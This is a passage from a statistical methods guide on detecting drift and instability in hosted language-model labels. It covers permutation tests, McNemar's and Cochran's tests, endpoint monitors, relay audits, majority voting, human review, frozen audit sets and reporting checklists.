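The log should also record the model identifier from both the request and the response. *Specification Before Generation* (2026), a study of AI-written code, recorded both for each of its 500 outputs. Its list of models changed because a host withdrew an open-weight model and then, on the day of the run, a new OpenAI model superseded the planned one.

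Researchers can also use logs to find mistakes in a study's description of its methods. Tian (2026), in *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, had seven models rate humans and AI systems on attributes such as creativity. The submitted article gave a limit of 40 tokens per rating, but the token log showed that the limit had been 12. The host had not documented its default sampling settings, so Tian could not be sure of matching them in a later test. Setting every value that the API accepts is safer than relying on defaults.

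A control whose replies never vary, such as Suzuki's open-weight model on a batch-invariant server, can show whether a change comes from the user's own software. If its labels change between weeks, the user should check their own programs and server before suspecting the provider.

### Disagreement within and between weeks

Repeatability is agreement under identical conditions, and reproducibility is agreement under deliberately different ones. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured both for medical diagnosis in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*. They tested three models on 518 exam questions and 90 real cases of rare disease, using five prompts and running each combination 100 times, for 912,000 replies in total. Neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with diagnostic accuracy.

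That study varied the prompt, whereas a test for drift varies the week. Repeatability and reproducibility must also be measured with the same kind of comparison. Shyr and colleagues measured repeatability by comparing the meanings of single replies, but measured reproducibility by comparing averages of 100 replies per prompt. Averaging removes most of the run-to-run variation, so reproducibility can come out higher than repeatability even if the prompts make a difference. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) adapted the framework to questions about bird flu, with 30 replies per prompt, and added a statistical test of the difference between the two scores. Such a test can detect the effect of a changed condition only if both scores come from single replies. Likewise, a test for drift should compare single runs from each week, not each week's most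 frequent labels.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 items five times in each of two weeks. This gives ten pairs of runs within each week and 25 pairs between the weeks. On average, 80 labels (8%) differ between two runs from the same week, and 110 (11%) differ between two runs from different weeks.

The three-point gap measures how far the label probabilities moved. If the model gives item *i* the label *k* with probability *qᵢₖ* in the first week and *rᵢₖ* in the second, the expected gap is:

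between-week *D* − within-week *D* = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ ½ Σₖ (*qᵢₖ* − *rᵢₖ*)²

The expected gap is zero only if no probability changed. With two labels, it equals the average squared shift in probability across items. A gap of three points could therefore mean that 3% of the items switched labels completely, or that the probabilities for 12% of them moved by 50 points. Small shifts are hard to detect this way, since a ten-point shift on every item adds only one point to the gap.

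It also helps to list the disagreement rate for every pair of runs in date order. If the system changed on Wednesday of the first week, the runs from Monday and Tuesday will disagree with all later runs. The average for that week would hide the date of the change and make the gap between the weeks look smaller.

### Reshuffling the runs

A permutation test shows whether chance could explain the gap. It splits the ten runs into two groups of five in every possible way and recalculates the gap for each split. There are 126 distinct splits, half the 252 ways to choose five runs from ten, because choosing either group gives the same split. The p-value is the share of these splits, including the real one, with a gap at least as large as the real gap.

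The 45 pairs of runs in the example disagree on an average of 9.7% of the items. Across random splits, disagreement also averages 9.7%, both within and between the groups. If the real split has the largest gap of the 126 possible splits, the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. If six other splits have gaps at least as large, it is 7/126, or about 0.056.

The number of runs limits how small the p-value can be, however large the change:

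| Runs in each week | Distinct splits | Smallest possible p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 462 | 0.002 |

With three runs in each week, the test cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold even if every label changes between weeks. Adding more items would give a more precise estimate of the difference between weeks, but it would not lower the smallest p-value the test can produce.

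The test assumes that the runs are interchangeable if nothing has changed between the weeks. It moves whole runs, so the labels within a run don't have to be independent. But runs in the same session may be more alike than runs from different days, for example because the same machines handled them or the provider returned stored answers. A difference between two sessions could then look like a difference between two weeks.

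The remedy is to reshuffle whole sessions, keeping the runs of each session together. The comparison should also leave out pairs of runs from the same session, so that it compares pairs from different weeks with pairs from different days of the same week. The limits in the table then apply to the number of sessions. With five sessions per week, the p-value can still be as low as 0.008. Two sessions per week allow only three splits, so the p-value can't go below 0.33. One session per week allows only one split, so the p-value is always 1.

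Frequent testing also produces false alarms. With a significance threshold of 0.05, 20 independent comparisons of an unchanged system have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A user who tests every week needs a stricter threshold or a method designed for continuous monitoring.

### Tests of the error rate

McNemar's test can show whether the error rate changed between two runs. It uses only the items that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the error rate has not changed, each of these items is equally likely to have gone in either direction, and the p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

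The same test works for other yes-or-no outcomes. Suzuki used it to compare Claude Haiku 4.5 accessed through the Claude API and through Amazon Bedrock. Four prompts had label changes only through the Claude API, and no prompts had them only through Bedrock. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so the p-value was 0.125.

Cochran's Q extends the comparison to any number of runs. If *eⱼ* is the number of errors in run *j*, *ē* the average number of errors, and *D* the average share of items that change between right and wrong from one run to another, then:

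*Q* = 2 × Σⱼ (*eⱼ* − *ē*)² / (*n* × *D*)

If the error rate has not changed, *Q* should be close to one less than the number of runs. In the earlier example of five runs with 112 to 127 errors, the squared differences add up to 126. If *D* is 8%, *Q* is 3.15 and the p-value is 0.53, so the error rates are consistent with no change. If *D* is 2%, *Q* is 12.6 and the p-value is 0.013. Here the same error rates are evidence of a change, because they should differ less when so few labels vary.

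Both tests can miss drift completely. Suppose the three-point gap in the two-week example comes from 30 items that always got one label in the first week and always got another in the second. If 15 went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, the expected error rate is the same in both weeks. Two runs from different weeks then differ on about 110 items, roughly 55 in each direction, so neither test has a difference in error rate to detect. McNemar's test would need a split of about 66 to 44 to reach a p-value of 0.05.

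The permutation test would almost certainly detect this change. Exchanging just one run between the weeks would reduce the expected gap from 3 points to 0.8, so the real split should have a clearly larger gap than the other 125.

Zhou and colleagues applied Cochran's Q to the five runs in their programming study and found no sign that the runs differed, with p-values of 0.90 and 0.56 for the two prompts. They note that this test could not detect drift during the hours that a batch of requests takes, and recommend recording the time of each request or interleaving requests from different runs.

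### A sudden drop in Claude Opus 5's score

*Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows how a study can go wrong with too few repeated runs. It tested models on 30 mechanics problems with no valid solution, such as a beam carrying more than its collapse load. A model passed if it reported that it could not solve the problem or withheld an answer. Claude Opus 5 passed on 23, 26 and 29 problems in three runs on 29 and 30 September 2026. In a new run that started about a day after the first collection, it passed on only 12.

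The prompts and the reported model identifier had not changed. Two other Claude models scored about the same as before (9 instead of 7, and 27 instead of 28), and Opus 5 still solved 28 of the 30 valid versions of the problems. Yang and Wang say they cannot tell whether the hosted model had changed or its run-to-run variation was wider than three runs had shown. They had not logged the version of the command-line program for each call.

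The score of 12 was 14 below the average of the earlier runs. Independent errors could hardly explain that drop, because the score on 30 independent problems has a standard deviation of at most 2.7. But the problems came in five families of six, and those within a family shared the same kind of structure, so a model may handle them all in the same way. The 18 failures must have involved at least three families. If the way the model handles a family can change from one run to the next, the score can vary much more than it would if errors were independent.

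McNemar's test cannot settle the question, because it also assumes that the problems are independent. If 11 problems had gone from pass to fail since the lowest-scoring earlier run and none had gone the other way, the test would give a p-value of 0.001, but that would be too small if problems in the same family changed together. A permutation test on whole runs allows for related problems, but with three old runs and one new one, there are only four ways to choose which run counts as new, so the p-value cannot be below 0.25.

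Three more runs straight after the low score would have brought the number of splits to 35 and the smallest possible p-value to 0.029. They would also have shown whether 12 was typical of that day. Sessions on the following days could have shown whether the change lasted.

### What a null result rules out

When a test finds no drift, the system may still have changed by less than the test could detect. Suzuki calculated that five identical answers to one request rule out only a chance above 45% that the answer changes on a given run. Ten identical answers lower this limit to 26%, and 30 lower it to 9.5%. Getting below 5% takes 59.

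Testing more items gives a tighter upper limit on the share of items that change. If none of 70 items changes, the upper limit is 4.2%, which would still allow 420 changed labels in a collection of 10,000. Getting the limit below 1% takes about 300 items with no changes.

Tian tested the seven models again in September 2026. The host had retired all of them since the original test in June, but their weights were public, so Tian could run the same versions on another machine. The average ratings for the eight attributes correlated at 0.98 with the earlier ones. Tian had not decided beforehand how small a difference would count as no change, and so reported non-significant differences only as "no detected change", not as evidence that nothing had changed. The machine and software had changed as well as the date, so a difference would have had several possible causes.

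An upper limit on run-to-run variation is more informative than a non-significant test result. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents handle permissions, ran five open-weight models five times under 12 conditions each. On average, a single run's pass rate was 3.0 percentage points from the mean of its five runs. A one-sided test ruled out a true average of 3.5 points or more, but did not rule out 3 points. The measured distance is about a tenth too low because each run is included in the mean it is compared with. A limit of about 4 points would therefore be safer.

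A bootstrap over whole items can also put a limit on the gap between weeks. If its 95% interval ran from −0.4 to 0.9 points, the data would be compatible with a complete switch on up to 0.9% of the items. The user should decide before the first run how large a switch would be acceptable. The interval accounts only for the choice of items, not for variation between sessions, so each week still needs several sessions.

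### Monitoring the whole distribution of replies

Repeating a full set of items every day is expensive, so several groups have built monitors that send short standard prompts and compare the distribution of replies, which can change before any label does.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of replies to the same prompts, either from two providers or from one API at different times. The main tests used 25 prompts and, from each source, an average of ten replies per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the average similarity within one set plus the average similarity within the other, minus twice the average similarity between them. Similarity is the number of positions at which two replies have the same token or character. A permutation test can supply the p-value.

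If similarity is 1 for identical labels and 0 for different ones, this statistic equals twice the amount by which disagreement between weeks exceeds average disagreement within a week. In the two-week example, it would be 0.92 + 0.92 − 2 × 0.89, or 0.06. Longer replies are rarely identical, so Gao and colleagues needed a finer measure of similarity.

The test detected compressed and watermarked versions of open models with a median power of 77.4%, meaning it found the difference in about three quarters of trials. In summer 2024, it found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models differed from the weights Meta had released. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers tested, and all of its endpoints passed.

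A pass shows only that the test found no difference on the chosen prompts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the method to check unofficial resellers of GPT and other models, warns that a pass does not prove that a reseller provides the advertised model.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that repeats such comparisons every few hours. Each time, it sends 800 short requests and converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each prompt, it calculates the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between old and new replies minus the average distances within each group. It sums these distances over all prompts and calculates a p-value with a permutation test. It combines the p-values from successive checks using a sequential method that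 accounts for repeated testing. When the combined evidence passes a threshold, it records a change and uses the latest replies as the new baseline.

In controlled tests with hourly checks, Stability Monitor detected a different model family, a new version, different serving software and a compressed model at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a temperature reduction from 0.7 to 0.6. On public endpoints for Kimi K2 in November 2025, it detected changes at nearly every check of the provider DeepInfra but none at Moonshot, which makes the model. Constant alarms like DeepInfra's may mean that requests keep reaching different machines, which is closer to ordinary variation than to drift. In December, another provider, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a switch to different hardware.

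Log-probability tracking needs far less text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over several requests in each period. It then takes the average absolute difference between the two periods' means and again applies a permutation test.

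Chauvin and colleagues compared three methods on 290 altered versions of five small open models, some with only one step of extra training. The score in this table is the chance that a comparison with an altered model gives a larger statistic than a comparison of the original with itself, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cost is for one set of requests per hour at GPT-4.1 prices:

| Method | Score | Cost per year |
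| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on each of 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The algebra test did well partly because it compared accuracy on each question separately, so gains on some questions could not cancel out losses on others. Its confidence interval overlaps with the one for log-probability tracking, and the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its lower cost.

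Log-probability tracking found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, in more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints. It found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints. Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. Two of the providers that Chauvin and colleagues asked did not reply, and two declined to give details, although one of these said it made changes regularly. Many users cannot use the method, because only 23% of the endpoints that responded through OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

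An alarm from any of these monitors does not show that a user's labels have changed. A small shift in the reply to "x" may leave every abstract in a review with the same label. A monitor may also miss a relevant change, such as a new safety filter that affects only topics its prompts don't cover. It makes sense to run a cheap monitor continuously and start an extra session on the frozen items whenever it raises an alarm.

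### A relay audit without a control

Some people reach models through relays, independent services that pass requests to a provider, often at a lower price. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They asked each of 25 questions five times through each relay and through the official API, and flagged a relay if its accuracy differed enough from the official API's. After 11 to 18 days, they repeated the test on 35 combinations of relay and model.

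Seven of the 35 results changed, as five flags disappeared and two appeared. Part of the difference came from the analysis, because the two rounds corrected for multiple tests differently. With the same correction in both, six results changed.

Wu and colleagues collected new official replies in each round, so a change in the official model would not by itself make a relay look different. But they did not test the official API as if it were another relay, so they could not tell how often a flag would appear or disappear when no relay had changed. They acknowledge this limit.

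They simulated the comparison 1,000 times for each model, drawing replies at random from two official collections, and none of the simulations produced a flag. But the simulations reused the same replies, so they could not include any variation between days that those two collections had missed. Across all the collections, official accuracy ranged from 95.2% to 99.2% for GPT-6 Astra and from 96.8% to 100% for Claude Opus 5.

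Three of the five flags that disappeared were based on accuracy differences of less than nine percentage points, so ordinary variation could easily have moved them across the threshold. One of the new flags is harder to attribute to ordinary variation, because a relay's accuracy on GPT-6 Astra went from 2.4 points above the official figure to 24.8 points below it. Some of its replies described events of the past year as still to come, while other replies to the same questions were correct, so the relay may have been sending part of its traffic to an older model.

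The missing control would have taken little work compared with testing 20 relays. Two collections from the official service on the same day would have shown how often the procedure flags a service that is identical to its reference. Comparing the first collection with another taken from the official service two weeks later would have shown how often the passage of time alone produces flags.

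## Reducing and reporting unstable labels

Only the provider can install software that makes a hosted model's replies repeatable, but users can run each item several times and combine the labels.

### Majority votes

The most common rule is a majority vote. Suppose an item has two possible labels and the model gives the less usual one with probability *q*. A vote among three runs returns that label when at least two of the runs give it:

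chance that the vote returns the less usual label = 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³

If *q* is 10%, the chance is 2.8%. Two single runs disagree on this item 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and two three-run votes disagree about 5.4% of the time (2 × 0.028 × 0.972). Items closer to an even split gain much less:

| Chance of the less usual label | Two single runs disagree | Two three-run votes disagree | Two five-run votes disagree |
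| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 18% | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 42% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| 40% | 48% | 45.6% | 43.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On an evenly split item, a vote is as random as a single run, however many runs it includes.

A three-run vote needs the third request only when the first two labels differ, because a third label cannot overturn two that match. At a disagreement rate of 8%, a vote on 10,000 items takes about 20,800 requests instead of 30,000. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that with two possible labels and random tie-breaking, a vote over an even number of runs is exactly as accurate as a vote over one run fewer, so a fourth run would not improve accuracy.

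With more than two labels, an odd number of runs can still produce a tie, and the tie-breaking rule may favour some labels. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a medical billing system that breaks ties by taking the first label in sorted order, so a tie between 2 and 4 always becomes 2.

### When the usual label is wrong

A majority vote across runs makes each item's most common label more likely, even if that label is wrong. If a model labels an item correctly 30% of the time, a three-run vote is correct 21.6% of the time and a five-run vote 16.3%.

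The effect on the error rate depends on the mix of items. Take the earlier pair of runs that made 120 errors each in 1,000 items, with 80 changed labels and 80 items wrong both times. The same counts could come from two very different sets of items:

- The model always mislabels 40 items and has an even chance of mislabelling another 160. Voting changes nothing.
- The model always mislabels about 76 items and has a 10% chance of mislabelling another 444. Three-run votes cut the error rate from 12% to 8.8%, and about 24 labels change instead of 80.

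Liu calculated the possible effect of a three-run vote from the results of two runs, assuming two possible labels and independent runs. Voting can change the error rate by at most half the disagreement rate, which is four percentage points here. Liu's full formulas give an error rate of 8.4% to 13.3% after voting, so voting could also raise it slightly. Voting is certain to help only if items labeled correctly in just one of the two runs are more than twice as common as items labeled incorrectly in both.

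In two high-temperature tests of small models on local machines, Liu's method guaranteed gains of at least 0.7 points. In a sample with a third run, the gains were 3.2 and 4.7 points. With Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.2, two runs disagreed on only 0.6% of items, and voting could not have gained as much as half a point.

On hard questions, voting can raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, asked two small hosted models 198 graduate-level science questions, about 64 times each. Voting among 64 answers made a right answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting made a right answer much more likely on a few questions. High agreement was a poor guide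 to correctness. On the questions where Llama's answers agreed most, its most common answer was right only 28.6% of the time.

Voting does not protect against drift either. If a provider's update lowers the chance of "keep" on an item from 60% to 40%, the chance that a three-run vote returns "keep" falls further, from 64.8% to 35.2%. Spreading the three runs over several weeks would only mix labels from the old and new systems.

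### Votes among three to five runs

In *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, Wang and Wang (2025) ran OpenAI models 50 times over 50 days on finance and accounting texts, at temperature 0. In the main test of voting, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini sorted sentences from US Federal Reserve statements into five categories, from "dovish" to "hawkish". Wang and Wang kept only the sentences on which the 50 runs disagreed, then built 50 artificial runs by voting among randomly chosen labels.

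Without voting, an average of about 86% of GPT-3.5 Turbo runs and 82% of GPT-4o mini runs gave a sentence its most common label. Voting among up to five labels raised these shares to 94% and 91%, and voting among 20 labels raised them to 98% and 95.5%. However, this test could not show whether votes from different weeks would agree, because every artificial run drew on labels from the whole 50 days.

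Wang and Wang also measured F1 scores on financial news sentences that had received different labels in different runs. An F1 score is 1 for perfect labelling and falls with both missed and false labels. Voting raised GPT-4o mini's score from about 0.75 to 0.84 but lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's from about 0.28 to below 0.23. They suggest that older models have more rigid boundaries between categories. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 Turbo's usual label for these sentences was mostly wrong, so voting made the wrong label more likely. They had added artificial examples to balance the categories, so the scores do not apply directly to the original sentences.

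Other studies found small or moderate gains from combining runs. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the consensus of three ratings was more accurate than the average single run, and for two models it beat even the best single run. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had AI agents based on four models answer 200 questions that required combining facts from several texts. Voting across three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points, because an early wrong step often led an agent to the same wrong answer.

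### Keep if any run keeps, or only if all do

A majority vote treats both kinds of error alike. A review team that fears missing a trial can instead keep an abstract if any run keeps it. A team that wants few false inclusions can require every run to keep it. These are the results of each rule for the eight abstracts in the first invented table:

| Rule | Trials missed | Abstracts wrongly kept | Abstracts a person checks |
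| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any single run | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority of three runs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep if any run keeps | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Keep only if all runs keep | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A person decides split items | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The first four rules all have an error rate of 25%, but only the any-run rule misses no trials. In Figalová and colleagues' screening study, adding the records chosen in the second run to those from the first would have found 15 more eligible studies but required reading 55 more records.

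The any-run rule can make some labels less stable. If a model keeps an abstract 10% of the time, at least one of three runs keeps it 27.1% of the time. Two sets of three runs would then disagree 39.5% of the time, compared with 18% for two single runs. For abstracts that the model keeps 90% of the time, the rule makes the labels almost perfectly stable.

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested the strict rule. Three open-weight models judged whether 200 mathematical proofs deserved a pass, and Grayzel combined three runs of each. These are the rates of agreement with human graders:

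| Judge | Average of the three runs | Majority vote | Pass only if all three runs pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 84.7% | 88.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.5% | 82.4% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.8% | 90.1% | 89.5% |

Requiring three passes clearly helped GPT-OSS and Gemma, which tended to pass too many proofs. DeepSeek's two kinds of error were already balanced, and its result under this rule was below its majority vote and its best single run (90.5%), though by only one or two proofs.

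Grayzel also combined verdicts from the three different models on 1,000 proofs. The majority vote wrongly passed about 107 proofs and wrongly failed about 30, while the unanimous rule wrongly passed 45 and wrongly failed 76. The best rule depends on which error is worse. Grayzel did not test an any-run rule.

### Sending split items to a person

Human review can correct split items that no vote can settle. Mehta's results show how much it could help. The last two columns assume that a person checks every question on which three runs disagree and always answers correctly:

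| Model | Error rate, one run | Error rate, three-run vote | Error rate after review | Share to review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | 17.8% | 7.5% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 19.9% | 6.6% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 24.4% | 6.9% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.8% | 27.7% | 17.2% | 35.3% |

Reviewing the questions on which the runs disagree would more than halve the error rate for three models, but a person would have to check over a third of the questions. These agents wrote free-text answers, so the share would probably be smaller with fixed categories. The remaining errors are questions on which all three runs gave the same wrong answer, so no reviewer would see them.

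*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a study of company accounts, prioritised 8,839 items for human labelling because three different models disagreed on them, and excluded 11,161 unanimous ones from review. The review therefore could not catch errors that all three models shared. Also checking a random sample of the unanimous items would show how often such errors occur.

Reviewers should label items without seeing the model's answers, as they did in that study. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to defer to a model's suggested label. Its reviewers see two conflicting outputs, which is meant to reduce this effect.

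*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, weighs the cost of a missed error against the cost of human review. If the reviewer is always right, a label is worth checking when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of review divided by the cost of a missed error. The study sets this ratio at about 0.64, so only labels with more than about a 64% chance of being wrong are worth checking. If a missed trial costs a review team 50 times as much as reading an abstract, the threshold falls to 2%, and the team may need to check many unanimous exclusions too.

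### A frozen audit set

Combining runs does not stop drift, so a long project also needs a fixed set of items to rerun later. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) recommends about 100 items: 60% clear examples, 30% close calls and 10% unusual cases. Researchers store the set with a hash, a short code that changes if the set is edited. They rerun the set whenever the provider, model version or settings change, and also at regular intervals, such as every quarter.

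The protocol compares kappa before and after the change. In its worked example, kappa measures agreement between the model and human consensus labels:

| Change in kappa | Action |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 0.05 | Continue |
| 0.05 to less than 0.10 | Investigate |
| 0.10 or more | Stop, then diagnose or return to the old version |

Camuffo and colleagues call these thresholds "recommended defaults", but the same numbers cannot suit every model and set of labels. Suppose the audit set has 100 items, two equally common labels and a disagreement rate of 8% between ordinary runs. Each extra disagreement lowers kappa by 0.02. If disagreements are independent, an unchanged system would cross the 0.05 threshold about 37% of the time and the 0.10 threshold about 11% of the time. With 1,000 items, it would cross the 0.05 threshold less than 1% of the time.

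Rare labels make fixed thresholds even less reliable. If five of 100 items are truly "yes" and a model finds four of them, with one false "yes", kappa is 0.79. If the model misses one more, kappa falls to 0.65, so one changed label would stop the project.

A better threshold is based on the system's own variation. The user can run the audit set on several days before the project starts, then choose a limit that differences between those runs rarely exceed. Comparing the new labels with the old ones, as well as with the human labels, reveals changes that can cancel out in kappa or the error rate.

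### What to report

Researchers who repeat a run can report only the most favourable result, which Wang and Wang call "G-hacking". In the five-run example, they could report an error rate of 11.2% instead of the mean of 12.0%. Wang and Wang recommend stating the number of runs, how the researchers combined them and how consistent they were. Camuffo and colleagues' checklist adds the provider, model version, date, settings and rate of invalid answers.

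A short table can hold the essentials. This one uses the five-run example and lists what to add where the example has no figures:

| Entry | Five-run example |
| --- | --- |
| Items | 1,000, with two possible labels |
| Runs | 5, not combined |
| Dates and hours | To add: start and end of each run, with time zone |
| Deployment and returned version | To add: route, identifier requested and identifier returned |
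| Settings | To add: temperature, reasoning effort and seed, or "default" |
| Invalid answers | To add: number in each run and how they were scored |
| Minimum, mean and maximum error rate | 11.2%, 12.0%, 12.7% |
| Pairwise agreement | To add, with 95% interval (possible range 76.0% to 99.3%) |
| All-run agreement | To add, with 95% interval (possible range 40.0% to 98.5%) |
| Changed labels in each direction | To add for each pair of runs (from best to worst run, 15 more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right) |

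The five error counts give only possible ranges for agreement, from no shared errors to the greatest possible overlap. The earlier estimate of 6.3% disagreement would imply 93.7% pairwise agreement, but it assumes independent errors, so it cannot replace a count of the labels.

A study that uses votes as its final labels should report agreement between votes as well as between single runs. This requires repeating the whole vote, so comparing two separate three-run votes takes up to six runs.
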